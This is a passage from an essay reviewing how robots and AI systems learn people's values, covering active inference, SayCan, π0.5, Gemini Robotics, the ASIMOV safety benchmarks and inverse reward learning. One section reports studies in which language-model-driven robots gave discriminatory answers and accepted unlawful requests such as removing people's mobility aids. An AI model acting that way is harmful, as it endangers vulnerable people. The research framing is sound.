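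They say that language models in 2023 mostly lacked a fast way to perceive what their actions had done. An animal sees the result of a movement almost at once, whereas developers trained a new generation of a model perhaps once a year, and little of what the old one had caused fed into it. Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to close in three ways, listed here from the loosest connection to the tightest:

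- text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next;
- developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it;
- the model learns continuously from its own outputs and people's responses.

They also expected companies to pursue this deliberately, because a model that adapts quickly and acts independently is worth more. This has partly happened. Developers now routinely train language models on tasks in which the model runs a program, reads the result and tries again. Such a model learns from the consequences of its own actions, though mostly inside computers. Most systems still don't update continuously from what they do after release.

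Kulveit and colleagues also use the theory to explain some of the errors language models make. They ask the reader to imagine overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. Someone shouting about heretics and drawing a sword might be in a history book, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a listener trying to predict the next words would have to keep these possibilities open. They say it is unsurprising that a system trained this way sometimes presents fiction as fact. A model's output also becomes part of its input. Brains, by contrast, send a copy of each motor command to the senses, so that an animal can discount the effects of its own movements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest marking which words came from the model, which can be done without giving it a body.

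Their argument refutes the claim that language models are passive by nature, but letting a model perceive the effects of its actions might make alignment harder. They predict that such a model would tend to change the world to match its own predictions, even if nobody tried to make it more agent-like. Survival shaped an animal's expectations of warmth and food, whereas a language model's expectations describe what text is likely to contain, whether or not it is good. For example, many stories about family dinners contain a quarrel, so a model that tried to make dinners match its predictions might start one.

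This prediction is still speculative. Learning to predict text does not by itself train a model to make its predictions come true, and the training that turns language models into agents usually rewards them for completing tasks. Those rewards come from developers, so people outside the system again supply these agents' preferences.

### Does minimising free energy make anything matter?

Enactivists hold that a living being sorts its surroundings by what helps or threatens its survival, which they call sense-making. Active inference appears to describe something similar, and *A tale of two densities* argues that active inference is an enactive theory. According to the paper, critics have confused it with related theories that treat cognition as model-building by the brain, and so have overlooked how much of active inference concerns action.

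*The Problem of Meaning* concludes that if an artificial agent had to minimise expected free energy, it might have a norm of its own, by which things could go well or badly for it. The paper also considers the objection that a program that models an autonomous agent might not be autonomous, just as a model of a storm doesn't get anything wet, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

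The two-plan calculation suggests another difficulty, whatever the agent is made of. The robot can minimise expected free energy by sweeping or by sorting, depending on the preferences a designer typed in. A rule that can endorse either choice can't be what makes one of them better for the robot, because the rule gets its content from those preferences. In an organism, survival fixes some of the preferences, so the proposal is more plausible for a machine that has to keep itself going than for one that runs the same equations without having to.

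In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reject the supposed compatibility altogether. Much of their paper concerns autopoiesis, the property of a system, such as a living cell, whose processes continually regenerate the network that produces them and set it apart from its surroundings. They object that Friston derives autopoiesis from a loose analogy, treating any system that persists in a steady condition as if it were producing itself.

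Di Paolo and colleagues' deeper objection is that living beings develop, and in doing so change which variables describe them and which rules govern how they interact with their surroundings. The free energy principle assumes instead that a system settles into a pattern in which the probability of each of its states stays the same, even though energy keeps flowing through it. A couple without children, for example, has no settled level of concern for crayon drawings that a later event could disturb. Once they have a child, drawings become a new kind of thing in their lives.

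Di Paolo and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the two theories can never be reconciled, and they accept that free energy models can be useful for analysing data. Their point about change applies to value learning even for an engineer who sees no need for a theory of life or sense-making to build a helpful robot. A preference distribution and its list of outcomes may be correct and complete this year, but both will go out of date. De Vries expects that active inference agents could change the structure of their models while running, as new objects and relations become important. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't compare the approach with existing methods, so it is still unknown how well it would work in a household.

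### Which variables belong in the model?

An agent that minimises expected free energy looks for information as well as for what it prefers, so expected free energy might seem to solve the frame problem. Suppose the light over the table is so dim that the camera reads the lines correctly only half the time, which makes the ambiguity ln 2, or about 0.69. With the lamp on, the camera is right 95% of the time, and the ambiguity falls to about 0.20. If the plans to turn on the lamp and to leave it off are otherwise equal, the robot will turn it on and look, even though nobody wrote a rule about lamps.

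It does this only because its model already has a hidden state for what is on the napkin. If the model records only whether a napkin is there, it has no uncertainty about drawings for the lamp to reduce. The robot could be confident and still throw the drawing away. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes this as a general feature of statistical reasoning. Before making any inference, an analyst has to choose which quantities to condition on. New relevant factors have to enter from outside, for instance through another observer or exploration. A child who shouts "that's mine" would be such an observer if the robot's model could represent that information.

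Supporters of active inference have proposed several explanations of relevance. One is that the agent's prior probabilities already reflect what tends to matter. Another uses precision, the weight an agent gives to a prediction error based on how reliable it judges the signal to be. A driver in fog, for example, gives less weight to what they see and more to what they hear. These mechanisms can explain how attention shifts between things the agent already represents, and they seem to suit active inference better than a list of rules would. But they don't explain how the agent came to represent the right things, or why the weights are right in a new situation.

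*Habits and goals in synergy* treats the frame problem as especially serious for systems that receive their goals as input, since a goal can take so many forms even in vision alone. Its own system instead works backwards to infer what it should intend. That might reduce how much the system has to consider when it acts, but the programmer still assigned the goal in the simulations.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025) disputes a recent account, derived from active inference, that claims to solve the problem of relevance. Success would have been strong evidence that active inference is a theory of all cognition. The paper argues that neither this account nor earlier attempts based on active inference adequately explain how agents find what is relevant. It also holds that every other framework in cognitive science has failed so far, so this failure doesn't make active inference worse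 than its rivals. But designers can't assume that a system built on active inference will be able to tell what is relevant.

People can recognise relevance without a theory of how they do it, and a machine might be able to do the same. The lamp example assumed that someone had chosen the model's variables by hand, but a large network trained on video develops its own. Some of these could distinguish a drawing from a stain, even though nobody specified them.

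### Who sets the goal in learned world models?

In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a design for machines built around such a learned world model. His paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, separates prediction from preference. One module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The system then adjusts the actions to lower the cost.

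LeCun divides the cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost measures the robot's immediate discomfort, roughly as pain or hunger would, and the designers build it in so that learning can't alter it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Training can therefore improve the robot's predictions, but it can't change which outcomes are costly. This is an advantage for safety, because experience can't remove a cost the designers built in. But if the designers leave drawings out of the intrinsic cost, and include nothing that depends on them, the robot may predict accurately when drawings will be lost and still assign no cost to losing them.

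Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, tested part of this idea on real robot arms. Its developers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene. The network predicted an internal summary of those parts rather than their individual pixels. The developers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a version of the network how a robot arm's movements change what the camera sees. With this version, the arms could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data, even though the system had learned about the physical world mostly from video.

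A person gives the system a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system searches for movements whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture, as compared in its internal summary. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. For longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate steps.

Other systems also get their goals from people, though in different ways. Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own learned world model, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations, but its researchers rewarded it for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a user or a program can explore. When its developers put an agent inside these worlds, they gave the agent a goal, and Genie 3 predicted what would happen next without any information about that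 goal.

With a goal picture, the parents could show a robot what they want without listing anything. They could photograph the dinner table after clearing it themselves, with the drawing safe on the sideboard. But the photograph would also show which way the chairs were facing, how far the curtains were drawn and the cat asleep by the radiator. When the robot measures how closely the room matches the photograph, it has to give each of these details some weight, and the photograph doesn't indicate that the parents would be upset only if the drawing were missing.

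## What have robots learned about people's homes, tasks and safety?

Most people would rather tell a robot what they want than show it a photograph. Many roboticists now use language models to turn a request such as "clear the table" into actions a robot can carry out. Their robots have cameras and arms, and some have learned from recordings made in dozens of homes. Researchers can therefore check what physical experience adds to what a model has already learned from text.

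### Useful and possible

Google's SayCan is old for a robotics system, but it keeps the two sources of knowledge unusually separate. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-armed robot on wheels with a set of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The system had to turn a request like "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into a sequence of these skills. A language model alone might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't work it.

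SayCan gives every skill two scores. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a sensible next step, given the request and the steps so far. Another network uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. SayCan multiplies the scores, carries out the skill with the highest product, and repeats this until the best next step is "done".

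Suppose the language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3, but the robot would succeed in picking up the vacuum cleaner one time in five and the sponge nine times in ten. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot picks up the sponge.

Ahn and colleagues call the chance of success an affordance, a term for an action that an object or place makes possible for a given body. The network learned to estimate this chance by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Researchers call a network that estimates expected reward a "value function", but "value" here does not refer to what people value. Much of the practice took place in a simulator, so the network's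 estimates were based partly on what a simulated body could do.

The researchers tested 101 instructions in a replica of an office kitchen. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it used only the language model's score. The paper claims that grounding nearly doubles performance, but in this comparison it roughly halved the errors, from 33% to 16%. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as putting a can on the counter when part of the job was already done. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), and the language model alone planned two (18%). With so few instructions, the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect practice to help with this kind of task.

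Performance fell further when the researchers removed the language model and fed whole instructions directly into the network that moves the robot. The robot then completed none of the 101 tasks.

One person told the robot they had just worked out and asked for a drink and a snack to recover. It brought water and an apple, although there were also fizzy drinks and crisps. The robot had learned from text which of these a tired person would prefer. Practice at gripping wouldn't have taught it this, since it could presumably grip them all.

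SayCan would do badly with the child's drawing on the napkin. Its language model never receives the camera image, and the rest of the system uses what it observes in the room only to estimate each skill's chance of success. A napkin with crayon on it is as easy to drop into a bin as any other. If a parent mentioned the drawing in the request, the language model might give the bin a lower score, but the success scores would stay the same because they reflect what the robot has learned from practice about what it can do, not what it should do.

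SayCan had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", so it might also have failed if a parent had told it to "clear everything except the drawing". Ahn and colleagues found that it handled negation better if the language model first wrote a short explanation of the request. This changed how they used the language model and required no further practice with objects.

### Movements in place of words

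Google DeepMind dropped the strict separation in RT-2, a vision-language-action model from 2023. Its researchers took a network trained on images and text from the web, wrote robot movements as strings of numbers, and trained the network to produce those strings as it would produce words. The web training helped the robot respond to unfamiliar objects and requests, but didn't teach it movements that were missing from the robot data.

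The company Physical Intelligence developed the approach further for work in homes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that controls robots with wheels, two arms and four cameras. Each robot example in its training contains what the robot sensed, *o*, an instruction, ℓ, and the movements that followed, *a*. Training adjusts the network π to maximise the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, ℓ),

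which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible. This is how a language model learns to predict the next word, with movements in place of words. The formula contains no score for how well things turned out. If the model treats people's belongings carefully, it does so because the recordings contained careful movements or because something else in its training made them more likely.

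For longer jobs, the model first writes down a next step, *s*, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*s* | *o*, ℓ) × π(*a* | *o*, *s*).

Like SayCan, this multiplies two factors. The first is the probability of choosing a step, and the second is the probability of moving in a particular way, given that step. Neither is a chance of success. Both depend on camera images, so crayon marks could in principle affect either. But given the step, the movements don't depend on the original instruction. If a parent says "clear the table, but keep anything the children made", and the model writes "put the napkin in the bin", the second factor doesn't include the parent's exception, so only the choice of step can save the drawing.

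The network sends new targets to the arms, grippers and wheels 50 times a second. Simple controllers follow these targets, with no collision checks or separate path planning. Keeping a wine glass upright therefore also depends on what the network has learned.

Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned images and questions from the web. In a later phase they added examples in which an expert talked the robot through a job, choosing each step in turn.

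The finished model put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket in three homes that had contributed no training data. Its score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so getting half the dishes into the sink scored about 50%. In mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

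That result suggests a limit to how much a robot gains from knowing a particular household, at least for tasks like these. Sinks and drawers are similar enough that a robot can learn about them from a hundred other homes instead of the one where it works. Families differ much more in what they want to keep, which the experiment didn't test.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Black and colleagues tested what each kind of data contributed by training versions of the model without it. They ran ten trials per version and task in mock homes. The table shows the main results, where "worse" means clearly worse than the full model.

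| Data removed | Four household tasks | Finding named objects of unfamiliar kinds | Choosing the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images and text | No significant difference | Worse | Worse |
| Fixed arms in other homes | Worse | Worse | Not tested |
| Robots in laboratories | Worse | Worse | Not tested |
| Experts' spoken steps | Not tested | Not tested | Worse |

The web data mattered when someone named a kind of object that the robot data didn't include, and when the model had to choose what to do next. It made little difference when the robot handled familiar kinds of objects. Data from other robots had a broader effect, and removing both kinds of that data hurt performance more than removing only one.

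These results fit the view that text and images help a robot decide what to do, while robot data helps it learn how. The experts' instructions don't fit completely into either category. They made up only about 11% of the examples of choosing steps with the wheeled robots, but leaving them out made the model significantly worse. They record a person's judgement about what to do next in a particular room, which is closer to evidence of what people want than a web caption or a successful grasp.

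Black and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose the steps, giving it a description of the task and a list of common steps but no further training. It did worse than every other method, so general knowledge from text wasn't enough to direct this robot. It's unclear from this test whether GPT-4 misjudged what people would want or only what the robot could do and how much of the task it had finished. Current models are also far stronger. The full model did better than a human expert who chose the steps. The expert presumably knew more about kitchens, but the model may have learned which steps this robot was likely to carry out well.

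π0.5's sources didn't include video of people, so none of these versions tested its effect. V-JEPA 2 is better evidence that learning from video can replace much of a robot's physical practice, because it learned mostly from internet video.

Some of what robots learn carries over to different bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks taught only to the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot also worked on a humanoid called Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms. Parada (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that by July 2026 the company could adapt a model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If a robot could learn about the world only through its own body, skills shouldn't transfer this easily. But all these robots have arms for handling objects, so the results don't show that a model could do without robot data.

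### A planner that can see

Google DeepMind's robots again divide the work roughly as SayCan did. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the job and talks to people, then passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner processes continuous video, so it can follow the robot's progress and retry a step that fails. With video, it could also detect a drawing on a napkin, which SayCan's language model could not.

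The planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to its technical summary, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Its developers trained it on the same data as that model, plus data for reasoning about physical tasks. Most of its information about families and their belongings therefore probably comes from the same sources as a chatbot's.

The robots' hands are less reliable than fluent planning might suggest. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an Italian trade report, gives the company's success rates for Apollo:

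| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking objects up from a table | 68.4% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The robot used one type of hand for picking objects up from the table and another for the remaining tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they show how much physical skill was still missing in mid-2026. The planner also made mistakes, and when given a frame of video, it was right only 57.4% of the time about which fifth of the task the robot had reached.

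In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version in November 2026 as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, puts its success rate in laboratory tests 30–100% above its predecessor's. Apollo robots using it assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Some of the system's experience comes from thousands of simulations that a generative AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, created from real camera data.

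All these figures come from the company. They measure whether the robot finished the task, so a robot that cleared every table would score 100% even if it threw away every drawing.

### Hot coffee and heavy boxes

Tests of safety judgement come closer to measuring what people would mind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for "semantic safety", which concerns dangers that depend on what things are and how people use them. For example, a robot could put a plastic bag into a cot without hitting anything, but the bag could suffocate a baby.

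Sermanet and colleagues had AI models generate rules from data about undesirable situations, rather than use a few abstract laws like those of Asimov's fictional robots. The models combined these rules into "constitutions", or lists written in ordinary language. An automatic process then amended the rules, partly by considering cases with different circumstances. The amendments tended to make the rules more general and could bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's, whether people or models had written the original constitution.

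If a written rule improves a model's answer, the model didn't need new bodily experience to do better. It presumably already knew enough about bags and babies to apply the rule. But a constitution has the same weakness as a list of penalties, since the robot still has to notice when a rule applies.

A second version of the benchmark tests whether models can recognize danger visually as well as in text. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) give two examples of the common sense they mean: a box may be too heavy to lift, and nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. A robot could learn the limits of its own body through practice, but holding a hot cup would not teach it that the coffee could burn a child, because the heat does not harm a metal gripper.

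Jindal and colleagues built the test from real hospital injury reports and a list of safety constraints for robots. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's image and video generators to turn these into three sets of scenarios. The text set tests whether a model understands the risk and severity of an injury. The image set tests whether it obeys limits on what a particular robot should do, such as how much force it may use. The video set tests whether it recognises a danger as it develops.

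*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots before people rely on them, summarises the results as three gaps. Models did better with written descriptions of danger than with video and action. No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. The smaller models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large models on remote servers, but a remote model may react too late when a cup is already tipping.

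Models may do worse on video than on text because they rely on people to pick out what is relevant. A written description of a toddler reaching for a pan handle would probably leave out the curtains and the fruit bowl, but a video shows them too. The gap is only modest evidence for this explanation, because models may also be worse at recognizing what is in a video than at understanding text. A fairer comparison would use written descriptions of the same scenes that gave the curtains as much space as the toddler.

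The difficulty with robot bodies is a better argument for practice. A robot can't learn from general text how much its left arm can lift today. An engineer could give it the number, but a robot that had tried lifting things might also learn how its grip weakens when the arm is fully extended.

Hospital reports are a sensible source on what harms people, and they don't depend on a robot company's guesses. But they leave out nearly everything that bothers people without injuring them, such as a robot throwing away a drawing or reading a private letter aloud in front of guests. A model could do very well on the injury scenarios and still be poor at identifying which possessions matter to a family.

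A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planner's decisions while it directs a robot. Parada explains that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help would work well for the drawing, since a parent could answer in two seconds. But the robot will ask only if its planner detects that something is uncertain.

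The company also reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. This is useful, and the robot can do it without knowing what the person cares about. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the ability of its robotics models to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and tells developers not to use ER 2 where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

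*ARC* accepts that tests like ASIMOV-Agentic are necessary, but points out that they don't establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. The same is true in homes, where one family may be happy for a robot to open the post and tidy the desk but their neighbours would object, so no general benchmark can specify what is allowed in both.

### Who receives the concern?

Robots that learn judgement from text also learn people's prejudices. Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models on decisions a robot might face around people, including how close to come to someone, what facial expression to show them, and how to act in a rescue or when helping at home. They varied their descriptions of the people, for example by disability, nationality or religion.

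The models' answers were directly discriminatory, for example labelling people from some groups as untrustworthy. In separate tests with open-ended requests, models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as taking away people's mobility aids. An earlier study that Hundt and colleagues cite found that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

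Lifting a mobility aid such as a walking stick is easy for a robot arm, so a system like SayCan would estimate a high chance of success. Practice would teach the robot how heavy walking sticks are and where to hold them, but not that the owner can't reach the bathroom without one. The robot would learn that only if it also observed the owner afterwards and its training took those observations into account.

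The models also probably didn't lack information, because the text they learned from must contain plenty about why people use walking sticks. The failure looks more like the gap between rating feelings and mentioning them. More capable models released since then may refuse such blatant requests more often. Subtler discrimination, such as a robot waiting slightly longer before helping some people than others, would be harder to notice. A robot that learns from recordings of people operating it could also pick up this behavior from them.

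### Could practice teach concern?

On this evidence, robots have learned mainly what they can do from physical practice, and most of what they should do from text, images and people's instructions. This is weaker evidence against embodiment than it may seem, because nobody designed the practice to teach concern. SayCan's reward depended only on whether the robot completed a skill, which people judged from video. A robot that knocked over a vase before picking up the sponge could still have earned the full reward.

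π0.5 had more opportunity to learn care, because it copied demonstrations. People often show what they value in how they handle things. They carry a full cup slowly, or pick a photograph up by its edges, and a model that imitates them might acquire these habits without having a rule about cups or photographs. It would then have learned something about people's values through a robot's body, although the values would still be those of the person operating it.

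The way Black and colleagues selected their recordings may have worked against this. For the second phase of training, they kept only successful recordings below a fixed length. An operator who paused over a napkin, noticed the drawing and carried it to another room would have produced a longer recording than one who threw everything away. The paper doesn't report how many recordings the limit excluded or why they were long, so it may never have excluded one like this. Even so, the limit would favour haste, just as a reward function that deducts a point for every second would.

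A direct experiment would train two versions of a robot with the same web data and the same number of hours of practice. When training one version, the operators would take extra care to protect things that somebody might want to keep. The researchers would then put both robots in an unfamiliar home where one of the napkins has a drawing on it. The careful version might save more drawings only because it had learned to recognise them, so the researchers should also include things that no operator had protected, such as a milk tooth in a tissue.

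## How can a robot learn which features of a situation a person values?

A robot that copies a careful operator may learn to slow down near certain objects without learning what the operator was protecting. Inverse reinforcement learning methods try to work that out by searching for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well. An inferred reward function often carries over to new places better than copied behaviour does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who avoids spinach at home. A system that infers a dislike of spinach can also predict what that person will avoid in a restaurant.

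### From choices to weights

Many of these methods describe a situation by a list of features, which are numbers such as the length of a path or the count of broken vases. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

*r* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *f* is a feature and each *w* is how much the person cares about it, with a minus sign for things they dislike. The robot can measure the features but has to infer the weights. For that it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is that they choose better options more often, though not always:

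*P*(option *i*) = exp(*r*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*r*<sub>j</sub>).

If two options have the same reward, the person picks each half the time. If one option's reward is 3 points higher, they pick it about 95% of the time. The robot looks for weights that make the person's observed choices probable.

Suppose someone carries coffee across a desk. The straight route is 1.0 m long and passes over a laptop, while the route round the laptop is 1.4 m. The robot's model contains only path length, at a cost of 1 point per metre, so the routes score −1.0 and −1.4. The probability of the detour is

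e<sup>−1.4</sup> / (e<sup>−1.4</sup> + e<sup>−1.0</sup>) ≈ 0.40.

The robot would attribute the detour to noise, since an event with a 40% chance of happening doesn't need an explanation. We can add a feature for laptop exposure, which is 1 if the cup passes over the laptop and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight of −2. This lowers the straight route's score to −3.0 and raises the probability of the detour to about 0.83.

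A robot that starts out undecided between these two models should be about 90% confident in the second after seeing three detours in three trips. But a robot that has no laptop feature can't make the comparison. After ten detours, its model gives the whole sequence a probability of roughly 1 in 9,000, but it can adjust only the weight on path length, so it will conclude that the person likes long routes. It might then carry coffee the long way round an empty desk, or over a laptop if the longer route goes that way.

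### When the person has a different picture

In the coffee example, the person has a concept that the robot lacks. Rane and colleagues argue more generally that a machine has to match people's concepts before it can match their values. Their experiments cover the opposite case, in which the observer knows something the person doesn't. Someone who has never heard of bike lanes may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bike lane is might infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

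To describe this formally, Rane and colleagues distinguish the true rules for how actions change the world, *T*, from the simplified rules a person plans with, *T̃*, which they call a construal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan with *T*. The proposed remedy is to infer the reward *R* and the construal together from the observed path ζ:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

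They also give an upper limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × *R*<sub>max</sub> × *D* / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>.

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward available in one step, *D* is the largest difference between *T* and *T̃*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. The limit rises as any of these rises. For large mismatches, it is looser than Rane and colleagues suggest when they call it tight. If the person wrongly thinks an open passage is a wall, *D* is 2, its maximum. With γ at 0.9, the formula then allows a gap of 180 times *R*<sub>max</sub>, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times *R*<sub>max</sub>. So the formula shows that ignoring construals can be harmful, but not how harmful it is.

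The simulations are more convincing. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but in two of three mazes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings, which she thinks are locked, so she goes to the bakery once and the restaurant twice. A standard learner inferred with confidence that she preferred the restaurant. The joint learner allowed for the possibility that she hadn't realized the buildings were unlocked, and correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery.

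Rane and colleagues then showed abstract versions of the same paths to 100 people. In this hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98–99% in the three easier cases. The researchers conclude that people reason about one another's concepts. However, the instructions told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the openings, so the study shows that people can use this possibility when someone mentions it, but it is less clear whether they would think of it themselves.

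A learner can sometimes infer a person's goals even when the person has mistaken beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) recovers the same reward function from two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same corner of a grid but hold different beliefs about the environment. The learner does this by modelling each choice as depending partly on what the person expects to happen later.

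A more important limitation for the home robot is that joint inference only considers construals the learner already has. The researchers built both construals into the learner, so it already had the concept of an unlocked building and only had to infer whether Alice had it too. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. If the robot has no concept of a child's drawing, it can't use joint inference to work out whether the parents have one.

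### Showing the robot what it is missing

People can sometimes teach a robot a missing feature by moving it by hand. If a robot arm is about to pass over a laptop, the laptop's owner can push the arm aside, and the robot can treat the push as evidence about its reward function. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), when none of the robot's known features can explain a push, the robot asks for help with the missing feature instead of trying to fit the push to the features it has.

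The person then guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to the far end of the desk. A neural network learns a score, φ, that falls along each path. Training uses a version of the choice formula, in which the probability that position *A* has more of the feature than position *B* is exp(φ<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(φ<sub>A</sub>) + exp(φ<sub>B</sub>)). The robot adds the new feature to its reward function and infers a weight for it. In tests with a real seven-jointed arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning the whole reward from raw measurements and generalised better.

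*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach several features one at a time before demonstrating the task. But in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a learner that combined several kinds of feedback did better than the feature-teaching method whenever a feature was missing, even though the feature-teaching method received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. The teacher in that comparison was a program that knew the correct reward. Real owners may find it harder to say what they want, or may not have noticed that the robot is missing a feature.

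Pushes are also ambiguous, because moving an arm away from the laptop moves it away from the edge of the table as well, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person should sometimes rearrange the room instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person shifts objects until the movement is acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain the correction.

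They tested this by placing a cup, which the robot didn't need to avoid, next to the laptop. When the corrections changed the robot's motion, none of the models identified the laptop as the problem, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right preference, while the others avoided too wide an area or didn't connect the problem with the laptop.

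In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The older feature-teaching method treated open and closed cups alike because its input didn't include whether a cup was open. Two of the new models nearly ignored the laptop when the cup was closed.

These results are early, because Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and haven't yet studied how other people would use the method. They also specified by hand which types of object the robot could distinguish and whether each was open, fragile or hot. Those descriptions don't distinguish a napkin with a drawing on it from any other napkin, so parents who repeatedly moved the drawing to the sideboard could teach the robot to keep away from all napkins.

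### What an untouched carpet reveals

A robot may not need corrections from its owners if it can learn from what they have already done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, corrections and the condition of a room, as choices from a set of options. If a carpet is spotless even though people could have taken a short cut across it, they have probably been avoiding it.

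Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed this idea into an algorithm. They liken the frame problem to the difficulty of listing everything a robot should not do. Their learner sees one snapshot of a room, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and considers every sequence of actions that could have led to it:

*P*(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *w*) = Σ *P*(past, *s*<sub>0</sub> | *w*).

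It then searches for the weights *w* that make the snapshot most probable. For instance, suppose that an owner who doesn't care about a vase has a 50% chance of breaking it each week, and an owner who does care has a 5% chance. If the robot initially considers both equally likely, finding the vase unbroken after one week makes it about 66% likely that the owner cares. Finding it unbroken after four weeks raises that to about 93%.

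Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, where the robot learned to walk around a vase that its instructions didn't mention. Methods that simply penalise change also saved the vase, but one of them made the robot immediately step on a moving toy train, since a broken train stays in the same place. The penalties also stopped robots from picking apples, whereas the new algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that the owner wanted more apples.

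The inferences weren't always right. When a battery was missing and the toy train was running, the algorithm inferred that the owner wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. The robot also broke a vase in a part of the room where she would never have walked, because an intact vase there doesn't show whether she was being careful. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

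The robot also needed a hand-coded list of features and exact knowledge of how the world worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned networks and reproduced particular skills in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. These tests involved a simulated body learning to move, a setting very different from a family kitchen.

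In a real home, this kind of evidence could be very useful. Somebody deliberately put the drawings under magnets on the refrigerator, so a robot could infer that somebody likes to keep them. The napkin is harder to judge because it is lying among dirty plates, where rubbish would also be. The robot also can't tell from the room how often the parents throw drawings away, because those drawings are no longer there.

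### Asking a language model for candidates

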